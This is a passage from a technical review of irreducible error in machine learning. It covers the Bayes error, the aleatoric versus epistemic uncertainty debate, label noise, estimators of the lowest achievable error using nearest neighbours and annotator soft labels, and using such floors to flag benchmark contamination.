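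Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023) later found in *Cliff-Learning* that the constant-plus-power-law form can fail on small datasets. They adapted networks already trained on huge collections of captioned images to small labelled datasets. On CIFAR-10, error at first fell faster than any power law. Training only a final linear layer reached human-level error about 1,000 times more efficiently than training a network from scratch. Its error then plateaued, while retraining the whole network kept improving in the same way as training from scratch. Both methods used the same images and labels, so the plateau was not the Bayes error.

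Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) make this argument explicitly in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, using more than 4,800 image models. They trained each model to classify one of two very large image collections, then tested the models on more than 20 smaller tasks. As accuracy on the large collection improved, accuracy on most of the small tasks levelled off well below 100%. They fitted these curves with a constant plus a power law in the error on the large collection, rather than in the number of examples.

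The constant for a given small task varied substantially with which large collection the model had trained on and how many labelled examples of the task it received. R* depends only on the task's inputs and labels, so it can't change with a model's training history. Abnar and colleagues instead attribute the plateaus to missing fine-grained features. For example, on images of colorectal tissue, features from the middle of the network worked better than those from its final layers.

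A plateau in the error therefore gives only an upper limit on R*. If a larger model or different pretraining lowers the error, the plateau was above R*, but even if nothing the developer tries lowers it, R* may still be far below the plateau.

### Wrong labels in the training set and in the test set

Hestness and colleagues list mislabelled training and validation examples together as causes of irreducible error, but the two have quite different effects. Suppose someone flips 10% of the test labels at random in the bell-curve example. A classifier with a true error rate e then has a measured error rate of 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e), or 0.1 + 0.8e. The lowest possible measured error, that of the Bayes classifier, rises from 15.9% to 22.7%, even though the patients are no harder to diagnose. Measured differences between classifiers also shrink by a fifth, so a real improvement of 1 percentage point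 shows up as 0.8.

If the flips are in the training set instead, and the test labels are clean, the floor stays at 15.9%. A noisy label is positive with probability 0.1 + 0.8η(x), which crosses ½ at the same x as η(x). The midpoint rule therefore still converges to the right boundary, but its average excess error rises from about 0.06/n to 0.08/n because mixing in the other class makes the sample means more variable, so the developer needs 36% more examples to reach the same error.

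The classifier's probabilities don't recover in the same way. At x = 2, where η is 98.2%, a classifier that fits the noisy labels perfectly predicts a probability of 88.6%. It picks the right class but with too little confidence, and more data of the same quality only brings a trained classifier's estimate closer to 88.6%.

Systematic label errors can also move the boundary. If annotators miss 20% of the positives and never mark a negative as positive, the noisy labels reach 50% positive only where η is 62.5%. A classifier trained on unlimited data with these errors puts its boundary at 0.26 and has a true error of 16.6%. If the test labels have the same errors, this boundary appears optimal. More of the same data will never remove the extra 0.7 or 0.8 points of error, even though they are not part of R*.

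### Adding a measurement

R* depends on the chosen inputs. Suppose each patient in the bell-curve example gets a second blood measurement that follows the same two bell curves as the first and is independent of it within each class. The average of the two measurements still has a mean of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, but its variance is ½ instead of 1. The boundary is now 1.41 standard deviations from each mean, and R* falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. A third such measurement lowers it to 4.2%.

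The gain depends on how much new information the second measurement adds. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.5 within each class, R* falls only to 12.4%. An exact copy of the first measurement would leave it at 15.9%. Training a bigger network on the original measurement can't lower R* either, because no function of x can recover information that x doesn't contain.

A new measurement can never raise R*, because the best classifier could ignore it. But it can make an individual case less certain. A patient with x = 2 has a 98.2% chance of being positive, which is 0.13 bits of entropy. If the second measurement is −2, it cancels out the first, and the chance falls to 50%, which is 1 bit. Gruber and colleagues prove that when uncertainty is measured by variance, leaving out a relevant variable overstates aleatoric uncertainty on average but can understate it for some cases.

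Extra features also require more training data. Heiss and colleagues write that more features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but typically increase epistemic uncertainty, especially if the features are not very useful. Wang and colleagues analyse a case that includes the two bell curves and adds features that carry no information about the class. With 99 such features, their approximation for a simple linear classifier gives an error of 24.0% after 100 examples in total, 17.0% after 1,000 and 16.0% after 10,000. The midpoint rule, using only the informative feature, reaches 16.0% with 100 examples.

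Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, conclude that aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced when a system can acquire other kinds of data. A diagnosis might start with cheap blood or urine tests and continue with a scan or a genetic test if doubt remains. The researchers use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to choose between labelling more examples and taking another kind of measurement.

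### Is the label "aleatoric" a matter of choice?

Gruber and colleagues use a die throw to show how much new measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty is purely aleatoric for someone who measures nothing about the throw, but it would disappear, at least in classical physics, if they could measure the die's starting position and every movement. Most real datasets lie between these extremes.

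When a variable z is missing, the variance of the label given x alone equals the average variance given both x and z, plus the average squared difference between the probabilities predicted with and without z. For example, η, the probability of a positive label given x, might be 50% for a group of patients, while a further test would divide them equally into patients at 90% and patients at 10%. The variance is 0.25 without the test and would be 0.09 with it. The other 0.16 is the squared difference between 50% and either of the better-informed probabilities. Whether a doctor calls that 0.16 noise or missing knowledge depends on whether they know about the test and can order it.

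Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the engineers who class uncertainty as epistemic when the modeller sees a way to reduce it, conclude from cases like this that the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" belong to a model and not to the world. On this view, calling an uncertainty aleatory mainly means that the modeller doesn't intend to reduce it. Uncertainty counts as epistemic while an engineer is still gathering information, and whatever remains when the engineer decides to stop becomes aleatory for that model. If somebody later finds another useful variable, part of it becomes epistemic again.

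Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, apply the argument to chatbots. A user's question may be too vague to have a single correct answer. The uncertainty is then aleatoric given the conversation so far, but it is also reducible, because the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. The follow-up changes the particular input string but not the set of possible inputs, which is still all strings of text. This differs from adding a test to a medical table, where the change in the set of possible inputs might seem to explain the paradox.

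The argument is right about the choice of inputs, but once that choice is fixed, the split isn't arbitrary. If two doctors agree that only the first blood measurement is available, R* is 15.9% for both of them, even if neither knows it. Most disputes of this kind disappear if people state which measurements they are counting.

Other disputes are harder to settle because researchers' definitions conflict even for fixed inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a learner that has ruled out every probability of a positive label except 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining models, it is at its maximum, as with the drawer that holds a double-headed coin and a double-tailed coin. If it means the number of models still possible, it is close to zero, since only two are left. A third group measures it by how much training data lies near the input, which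 the example doesn't specify.

Approximation error causes a similar conflict. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that the best model in the chosen family would still have with infinite data. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, count error caused by the family's limitations as epistemic, because a developer can choose a better family. In the example of the disease with high and low readings, the irreducible error of a single cut-off is 30% under the first definition and 10% under the second. Methods that subtract aleatoric uncertainty from the total to get epistemic uncertainty will therefore give different results under the two definitions.

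Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but they ask researchers to follow them with a definition and a purpose. They advise working from the source of an uncertainty and the task at hand. This seems sensible, since a developer who learns that 20 points of error come from having only one cut-off knows what to do about it without classifying the error as aleatoric or epistemic.

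### Young's two-region construction

Even with fixed inputs and a perfect model family, "more data" is ambiguous. Young shows this with a small example in which the input x is either 0 or 1. At x = 0, each label is an independent fair coin toss. At x = 1, a single hidden coin toss J has determined whether the labels are all positive or all negative. All the training examples have x = 0, and the task is to predict a label at x = 1.

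The labels at x = 0 are independent of J, so even a billion of them provide no information about it. The best prediction at x = 1 stays at 50%, with 1 bit of total uncertainty. Knowing J would determine the label there, so the mutual information between J and the label is also 1 bit, and all of the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure. A single example at x = 1 would reveal J and remove all of this uncertainty.

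This contradicts the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data. If more training data means more draws from the same source, the 1 bit never vanishes, so that definition would make it aleatoric, but under the mutual-information measure the aleatoric part is zero. Young concludes that no classification of the uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

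The construction still works if the labels at x = 1 are noisy. Suppose each label agrees with J 90% of the time. The uncertainty at x = 1 is then 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic. Examples at x = 0 still remove none of the epistemic part. Each example at x = 1 reduces it on average, and after k of them its expected value is at most 0.6^k bits, which is less than 0.01 bits after ten examples.

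Any positive share of training examples from the other region will eventually reveal J, but if the share is small, this can take a very large dataset. If one training example in a million has x = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 examples. Someone who looked for a decline over any ordinary range of dataset sizes would probably not see one.

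Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts instead of two. The table adds what a developer would have to obtain in each case.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The label of a patient at x = 0 in the bell-curve example | A new, informative measurement |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | The exact position of the bell-curve boundary | More examples from the same source |
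| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | The label at x = 1 in the two-region construction | Examples from a different source |

The uncertainty about the shirt shown to a digit classifier is mechanism-reducible, since no number of additional digits would teach the network about clothing. A developer can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind. Checking calibration on held-out data from the training source doesn't help either, because that data contains nothing like the shirt.

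### When more data raises the epistemic part

Young also proves that an extra observation can increase epistemic uncertainty. Let D be the data so far, Z the new observation and Y the label to be predicted. The average reduction in the epistemic part is

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D).

The first term is the information Z gives about J, and the second is the information Z gives about J once Y is known. If the training source carries no information about J, the first term is zero, so the reduction must be zero or negative.

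The increase in the epistemic part is zero in the two-region construction. To get an increase, Young uses a different problem, in which the label is a number and its average value is a smooth random function of x. All the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, and J determines how widely the function varies outside that range. As the number of examples grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic part at x = 4 rose by about a quarter, from 0.0166 to 0.0209 bits. More data near the edge of the range makes the predictions under the two values of J sharper, so the difference between them becomes more noticeable.

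A simpler example from the paper shows where the extra uncertainty comes from. Let J and Y be two independent fair coins, and let a sensor report whether they match. The mutual information between J and Y is 0 before the report, because knowing J doesn't help predict Y, and 1 bit after it, because J then determines Y. Y's entropy is 1 bit both before and after, so the report moves that bit from the formula's aleatoric term to its epistemic term without making Y harder to predict.

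The smooth-function example also depends on which unknowns J includes. Uncertainty about the function itself is a lack of knowledge, but because J covers only how widely the function varies, the formula puts the rest of that uncertainty in the aleatoric term. If J included the whole function, the epistemic part could not rise on average, because total entropy never rises on average with more data and the noise that would remain for someone who knew the function is fixed. Young's result is a reason for caution when computing mutual information with only some of the unknowns, but it doesn't mean that extra training data makes an ideal learner more ignorant.

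Young turns the result into a statistical test for problems where the possible values of J and their probabilities are known. If data from the current source can't reveal J, the epistemic part should never fall, so a significant fall rules this out. A flat curve doesn't show that the data can't reveal J, because learning might just be slow. The test gave the right answer in all ten runs on a problem where the data could identify J, and in all ten on a problem where it couldn't.

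### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble, a common practical estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fail in opposite directions.

Ensemble disagreement can fail to reveal epistemic uncertainty when training has a single best solution and every network finds it. Young trained small networks on many versions of the noisy two-region problem, each with a fresh J. Since J was equally likely to be either value and the available data carried no information about it, the best answer was always 50%. Early in training, ensembles of eight networks disagreed by 0.33 bits, mostly because of their random starting weights. After 30,000 steps, all the networks had learned to answer 50% and their disagreement had fallen to 0.0005 bits, although the true epistemic part was 0.53 bits throughout.

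The other failure occurs when many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Young analyses linear models with more weights than examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights only in directions the training data constrains. Each model keeps its random starting values in every other direction. If those values have standard deviation s, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input is s² times a number that depends on how much of the input lies in the unconstrained directions. Doubling s therefore quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty with the same data. In experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

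In the linear case, for a Bayesian who believes that the true weights have standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² times the same number. The ensemble therefore gets the scale wrong but still ranks inputs from most to least uncertain in exactly the right order. This ranking is enough to select the most unfamiliar 5% of cases for an expert, but comparing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty also requires the correct scale. If every network converges to the same answer, the ensemble can't provide the ranking either.

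Young places ordinary ensembles between these two extremes, since developers stop training early and tune the starting weights. The theorems show that disagreement can differ from the mutual information however good the networks are, but they don't determine how wrong a typical ensemble is.

### Reducible by some data

A natural reply to Young is that people who call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" mean that some data would reduce it, not necessarily more of the same data. In the two-region construction, one example at x = 1 is enough. On this reading, the measure doesn't contradict the definition.

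Young accepts this but argues that it concedes the main point. Whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data a developer can collect, so calling uncertainty epistemic no longer implies that a larger training set will reduce it. Many methods assume that it will. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source. Researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its estimates shrink as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did with their street scenes, and at least one widely used estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula.

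The theorem is a stronger objection to these practices than to the concept. Young doesn't claim to be the first to distinguish the source of an uncertainty from whether it can be reduced, and credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others, with related observations. The formal contradiction changes very little for someone who already says "reducible by examples from anywhere".

"Some data" must also be limited to labelled examples with the same features. If it included new measurements of the same patient, half of the aleatoric error in the bell-curve example would count as epistemic, because the second blood measurement lowers R* from 15.9% to 7.9%. Similarly, a sufficiently detailed record of a die's movement would leave almost no aleatoric uncertainty about the roll.

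## Estimating the lowest achievable error from data

We know R* is 15.9% in the bell-curve example because we chose the curves. A developer with real data doesn't know the curves. A plateau in a classifier's error gives only an upper limit on R*. A more precise estimate requires information about η(x), and ordinary datasets contain little of it because most inputs appear once, with one label.

### Why one label per input is not enough

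Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide the range into a billion equal cells. In one world, one coin toss per cell sets the label of every input in that cell, so R* is zero. In another, each input's label is a separate coin toss, so R* is 50%. A sample of 1,000 examples looks the same in both worlds unless two inputs fall in the same cell, which happens in about one sample in 2,000. In the rest, no method can tell whether R* is 0% or 50%. A million examples would be enough to tell, but with enough extra cells, a million would also be too few.

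Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation*, proved that no estimator of R* has a rate of convergence that holds for every distribution. Some estimators eventually reach R* whatever the distribution, but nobody can say in advance how much data they will need. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, state a similar limit for learning: no classification rule's error approaches R* at a specified rate for all distributions.

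Some practical methods therefore assume that η(x) changes smoothly, so that they can use the labels of nearby inputs in place of repeated labels for the same input. Others collect the repeated labels.

### Nearest neighbours and the unknown attacker

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. In a very large training set, the closest example has practically the same x, so its label is an independent draw from the same η(x). With two classes, this label differs from the new input's true label with probability 2η(1 − η). At η = 0.7 the error rate is 42%, compared with 30% for the best possible classifier.

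Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used this idea in 1967 to relate the classifier's error rate with unlimited data, R_NN, to the Bayes error. With K classes,

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ R* × (2 − R* × K/(K − 1)).

The nearest-neighbour error is therefore at most twice the Bayes error. Solving the second inequality for R* turns it into a lower bound:

R* ≥ (K − 1)/K × (1 − √(1 − R_NN × K/(K − 1))).

For the bell curves, R_NN is 22.5%, so R* must lie between 12.9% and 22.5%.

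Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, applied the lower bound to website fingerprinting. In this attack, an eavesdropper who can't read a person's encrypted traffic uses the number, order and timing of the packets to work out which web page the person is loading. Defences add dummy packets or delays. Researchers had mostly tested them against the best known attacks, but a defence that withstands those may still fail against a new one. A lower bound on R* applies to every classifier an attacker could train on a given set of features.

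The dataset contained 100 web pages, each loaded 90 times over the anonymity network Tor, so randomly guessing which page was loaded would be wrong 99% of the time. For Tor's ordinary traffic, the lower bound on an attacker's error was 6.2%. With Tamaraw, the strongest of the five added defences in this test, the bound was 69.0%. However, Tamaraw more than tripled the number of packets and made pages take over four times as long to load.

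The bound depends on the features. For ordinary Tor traffic, it was 20.8% with the features of a 2006 attack and 6.2% with those of a 2014 attack. Two later feature sets did no better than the 2014 one, which Cherubin takes as a sign that features were becoming hard to improve. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't rule out a better set.

Computing the bound on the raw packet sequences didn't solve this problem when Cherubin tried it. R* for the raw sequences can't be higher than R* for features computed from them, yet the raw sequences gave higher "lower bounds" than the best features did. This happened because Cover and Hart's inequality applies to unlimited data. In a space as large as that of packet sequences, the nearest of a few thousand examples is still far away, so the measured nearest-neighbour error is well above its limit, and the formula gives a lower bound that is too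 high.

No theorem establishes how much data is enough, so Cherubin checked the bounds by experiment. As the training set grew from 900 to 7,200 examples, each bound fell more slowly and stayed below the error of the actual attack that used the same features. An older method, based on an imaginary attacker with a table of all possible traffic, fails this check because it put the minimum error against Tamaraw at 91%, while an existing attack had an error of only 86.6%.

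### Estimating the overlap itself

Since R* is the area under both class curves, another approach is to measure the overlap directly. The Bhattacharyya coefficient does this with a formula that is easier to handle than the minimum of two curves:

B = ∫ √(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx.

It is 1 if the two classes have identical densities and 0 if they never overlap. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so, with π for the share of positives,

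R* ≤ √(π(1 − π)) × B.

A similar argument gives the lower bound

R* ≥ ½ × (1 − √(1 − 4π(1 − π)B²)).

For the bell curves, B is e^(−1/2), or 0.607, which puts R* between 10.2% and 30.3%. The range is 20 percentage points wide even though we know both curves exactly, so more data would not narrow it. The bounds are mainly useful when a formula for B exists, as it does for normal distributions with any means and variances.

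Without such a formula, a developer can estimate each density from the examples. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on every example of a class and adds the bumps up. The result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Another method, the generalised Henze–Penrose divergence, does not require estimating densities. It links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects every point, and counts the links between examples of different classes. As the amount of data grows, the share of such links approaches the average of 2η(1 − η), which is also the limit of the nearest-neighbour error. The method therefore gives the same range for the bell curves, 12.9% to 22.5%.

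Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, compared these methods on artificial data with known densities, so they could calculate the true R*. The easiest task had one cluster per class. The hardest looked like a bull's eye, with one class in the centre and on an outer sphere, and the other on a sphere in between. For each combination of task, number of features and sample size, they ran at least 2,500 simulations, with R* spread evenly between 1% and 49%. They called an estimator useful if 95% of its errors fell within a range less than 5 percentage points wide.

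This target is modest but not far from the best possible. Even the Bayes classifier's measured error varied over a range of 3.6 points across test sets of 1,000 examples per class, because some samples happen to be easier than others.

Nearest-neighbour estimators were the most accurate overall, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class to meet the target. On the bull's eye, they needed 2,500 with only four features, and with six features no estimator met the target at any sample size tested. With 12 features and 2,500 examples per class, the best estimator's errors still spanned nearly 15 points.

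Kernel density estimation did much worse as features were added. On a task with several clusters per class and 2,500 examples per class, its typical error was 1.6 percentage points with two features and 28 with ten. Always estimating 0% would have given a typical error of about 29 points.

The choice of nearest-neighbour estimator also matters. The classifier's own error rate was the best estimate of R* when there were few features, but the lower bound was usually better when there were many, because the error rate had become too high. Wheat and colleagues found no simple correction for the bias, because its size changed with the task, the number of features and R* itself. Every feature in their tasks helped to separate the classes, so removing useless features from a real dataset might make R* easier to estimate. But even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, and none of these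 methods is likely to work on them directly.

### Averaging soft labels

The number of features stops mattering if someone can supply η(x) for each input. R* is the average of min(η, 1 − η), and Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, compute that average over a sample of soft labels.

This estimator is right on average for any sample size. With exact soft labels for n inputs, its error is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 inputs and 95% probability, that is 0.7 percentage points, whether the inputs are single numbers or large images. This is consistent with the theorem about convergence rates, because an exact soft label contains far more information than an ordinary label. The method doesn't use the inputs, so a hospital could estimate R* from its doctors' stated probabilities without storing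 any patient data.

Exact soft labels are rarely available, so the usual substitute is the share of annotators' votes for each class. With few votes per case, this biases the estimate of R* downward, because the votes tend to be more unanimous than the true probabilities. With one vote, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is always zero. With three votes on a patient at η = 50%, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the patient's average contribution to the estimate is 25% instead of 50%.

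If independent votes for the bell-curve patients came from the true η(x), the estimate would be as follows on average.

| Votes per patient | Average estimate of R* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 11.2% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 50 | 15.6% |
| Exact η | 15.9% |

Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if we also know which class is truly more probable for each input. We can then average the share of votes for the less probable class across inputs, and the errors in the shares cancel out. Even one vote per input is then enough. But knowing the more probable class for every input means knowing the Bayes classifier, and with one vote per input the method amounts to measuring that classifier's test error.

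Without this knowledge, their guarantee for the simple estimator allowed a bias of up to 0.557 for 10,000 images with 50 votes each, which is useless because R* can't exceed 0.5 with two classes. In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reduced this limit to 0.00276, or about 0.3 percentage points, and proved that the estimator is never biased upwards.

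The proof uses the fact that the bias from using votes is largest when η is near ½. When η is well away from ½, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of votes, but at exactly ½ it shrinks only as 1/√m. If R* is small, few inputs can have η near ½. A developer can therefore bound the bias using any upper bound on R*, such as the error rate of the best existing classifier.

The figure of 0.00276 assumes that R* is at most 0.05%, the error rate of a neural network on the standard CIFAR-10 labels with the ten classes merged into two. But the people who cast the 50 votes per image disagreed more than that error rate allows. If we know only that R* for their labels is below 1%, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. That is still far below 0.557, but it is larger than the R* being estimated.

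### A network below the floor

The votes come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals versus artifacts, and estimated R* for each. They then compared the estimates with the errors of four neural networks. The best network, a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimated R* in all four cases, which should be impossible.

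They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set. CIFAR-10's test set contains near-copies of some training images, so they tested the network on a version without those copies and also on a newly collected test set. Its error rose slightly without the copies and much more on the new test set, but it stayed below the estimated floor.

The actual cause was a difference in labelling. The CIFAR-10 images came from web searches for each class. They were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people removed the wrong ones. The recorded class therefore came mainly from the search term attached to the full-size photograph. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes. A cat that was clear at full size might have become a brown smudge, so their votes overstate the uncertainty of the recorded labels.

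Ishida and colleagues then scored the networks against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes. The Vision Transformer's error was now equal to the floor or slightly above it. They conclude that the network had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H. If 80% of annotators call an image an animal, a network that answers "animal" is wrong 20% of the time on that image, and no answer does better. A network therefore reaches this floor by always choosing the annotators' majority class. The result doesn't show how well the original class can be recovered from the pixels, because a network may detect patterns that people can't see.

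For a second test, they created Fashion-MNIST-H by collecting several annotations for each test image in the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST. They merged the classes into two groups, upper-body garments and everything else, and estimated the lowest achievable error at 3.48%. A ResNet-18, a fairly small network, had an error rate of 3.85% against labels drawn from the annotations. Most of its error therefore came from disagreement among the annotators, and a better network could have removed only about 0.4 percentage points.

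They also estimated how predictable acceptance decisions are at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and converted the averages into probabilities of acceptance by fitting a curve to the final decisions. The estimated lowest achievable error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022, and was 8.0% in 2023.

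These figures assume that each acceptance decision is random, with a probability that depends only on the paper's average score. Ushio and colleagues interpret the floor for ICLR as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would reject good papers or accept bad ones. The data doesn't support that interpretation, because it contains no independent measure of whether a paper is good. The floor applies to predicting the decision from the average score alone, and someone who had also read the reviews might do better.

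### Repairing distorted soft labels

The soft labels from CIFAR-10H votes are consistently too uncertain. Doctors and language models used as annotators may instead give probabilities that are consistently too confident. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating soft labels against ordinary labels isn't enough on its own to correct the estimate. For example, always predicting the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but with two equally common classes it gives an estimate of 50% for R*, even if the classes don't overlap and the true value is zero.

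Isotonic calibration can correct distorted soft labels if each input also has one ordinary label. We sort the inputs by soft label, then replace the soft labels with the probabilities that best fit the ordinary labels and never decrease along the sorted list. For example, if the ordinary labels of five sorted inputs are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third are out of order. The method averages these two, giving 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. The estimate of R* is the average of the smaller class probability for each input, which is the average of 0, ½, ½, 0 and 0, or 20%.

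Five inputs are far too few, but the estimate converges to R* as the sample grows if the distorted soft labels are in the right order, meaning that an input with a higher η(x) always has a higher soft label. The values themselves can be badly wrong. The estimate's error then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), so eight times as many inputs halve the upper bound on that error. The order reduces the problem to one dimension, however complicated the inputs are.

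For CIFAR-10, this means that if annotators are more inclined to see an animal in one image than in another, the first image must also be more likely to have an animal as its original label. This is plausible as a general tendency but can't hold exactly with 50 votes, since two images with the same η(x) will often get different vote shares. Ushio and colleagues prove that random errors of this kind add a term proportional to their standard deviation, which is at most 7 percentage points with 50 votes, provided that the distortion is never flat.

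In one set of experiments, estimates of the lowest achievable error, R*, were much too high when computed from the raw CIFAR-10H votes, and every calibration method tested gave a more reasonable figure. The choice of method still mattered: on Fashion-MNIST, sorting the inputs into 25 bins and averaging the labels in each bin gave an estimate well above the error rate of an actual network.

An estimate below the best network's error could be wrong too, and real datasets offer no true R* to compare it with. Ushio and colleagues therefore used an existing test called FeeBee, which adds a known amount of label noise and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. Replacing a share ν of the labels with fair coin tosses changes the floor from R* to

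(1 − ν)R* + ν/2.

On real data R* is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best classifier, so the new floor must also lie between two known limits. These limits move closer together as ν increases, so the estimates from an estimator with a constant bias will eventually fall outside them. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most of the six datasets. The researchers can't explain why Platt scaling did so well, since its usual assumptions don't fit soft labels.

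### Three annotators per comment

Most datasets with repeated labels have far fewer than 50 votes per input. In GoEmotions, an average of 3.4 annotators labelled each online comment, using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines whether emotion classifiers had already reached the lowest achievable error on this dataset.

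With the emotions merged into seven classes, a widely used public classifier had an error rate of 38.8%. Treating vote shares as the true probabilities gave a floor of 25.8%, which would leave 13 percentage points for better models to remove. An estimator that corrects for the small number of votes gave a floor of 39.1%, which would mean the classifier was already as good as possible. The bias from having few votes also affects yes-or-no questions about a single emotion. On average across these questions, the method of Ishida and colleagues gave a floor of 2.7%, while two corrected estimates gave 3.7% and 11.2%.

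Some disagreement comes from careless annotators rather than ambiguous comments, so Inoshita also fitted a model in which each annotator sometimes gives a random label, and removed the estimated effect of those labels. The study split each comment's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the lowest achievable error and the other to score the classifier, so that the same votes weren't used for both. The estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and the treatment of noise.

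A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the floor is too high, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the floor and the error rate use different definitions of a correct answer. Under the study's rules, it can't be counted as superhuman performance.

The only claim that held under the most cautious choices was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. A better classifier might still remove up to about two thirds of the error, so this result doesn't show that progress on the benchmark has ended. A larger fine-tuned network had almost the same error rate as the smaller ones, but that doesn't show the remaining error is out of reach, because none of the five classifiers in the study was close to the strongest models of 2026.

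Even this lowest achievable error depends on which label counts as correct. Inoshita scored each prediction against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. If 75% of all possible annotators would label a comment "joy", predicting "joy" is wrong 25% of the time by this standard. The same prediction would almost always be right if scored against the majority vote of a large group of annotators.

### Balanced error and ranking

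The ordinary error rate can mislead when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 1%. Balanced error avoids this by averaging the error rates among positives and negatives, which gives this classifier 50%. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative.

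Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended soft-label estimation to both measures. The lowest possible balanced error is

E[½ min(η/π, (1 − η)/(1 − π))],

where π is again the share of positives. The best classifier for this measure predicts "positive" when η(x) is above π, not when it is above ½. There is a similar formula for the highest possible AUC, which compares pairs of inputs.

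For the balanced bell curves, the lowest balanced error is 15.9%, the same as R*, and the highest AUC is 92.1%. If only 20% of patients are positive, R* falls to 11.2%, although x separates the two classes no better than before. The lowest balanced error and the highest AUC don't change, so they are better than R* for comparing the difficulty of two tasks with different shares of positives.

When the soft labels are distorted, the 2026 paper again uses isotonic calibration, and the error also shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). But the guarantees weaken as one class becomes rarer, and people most often want these measures when one class is rare. In a simulation with 10,000 inputs and 20% positives, the calibrated estimates were close to the true values, while the uncalibrated ones were far off. Ushio and colleagues also adapted the FeeBee test to both measures.

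### Scores that are too good

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on its test questions and answers. The model's score then partly measures memory. The developer may not know about the contamination, because large training sets copied from the web can include published benchmarks. Ushio and colleagues suggest that a score near or above the best achievable one may be a sign of contamination.

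In the bell-curve example, the Bayes classifier makes 159 errors on average on 1,000 new patients, with a standard deviation of about 12. A classifier with only 100 errors would be about five standard deviations below that average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It probably either had access to the test labels during training or uses information about the patients besides x.

This reasoning requires a reliable floor. The Vision Transformer beat the estimated floor on CIFAR-10, even on a fresh set of images, because of the soft labels used in the estimate. Someone who had treated the estimate as exact would have wrongly concluded that the network had seen the test labels. A benchmark's creators can avoid part of this problem by adding label noise themselves, which gives them a floor they don't have to estimate. If they replace 20% of the test labels with fair coin tosses, no model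 that hasn't seen those labels can have an expected error below 10%.

The check can give reason to suspect memorisation, but it can't rule it out. For example, a model that would otherwise have an error rate of 30% on the 1,000 bell-curve patients would have an error rate of about 20% if it had memorised the answers for a third of them, which is still above the floor.

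## Splitting uncertainty by disagreement between models

The Bayes error is an average over many inputs, but a doctor may need to interpret a single scan. If the classifier gives a 50% chance of disease, the doctor wants to know whether a better-trained classifier would be more certain. One output can't show this, so researchers usually run several models on the same input and measure how much their outputs differ. *probly* (2026) still describes the entropy version of this method as standard practice, while noting criticism of it.

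### Entropy of the average, average of the entropies

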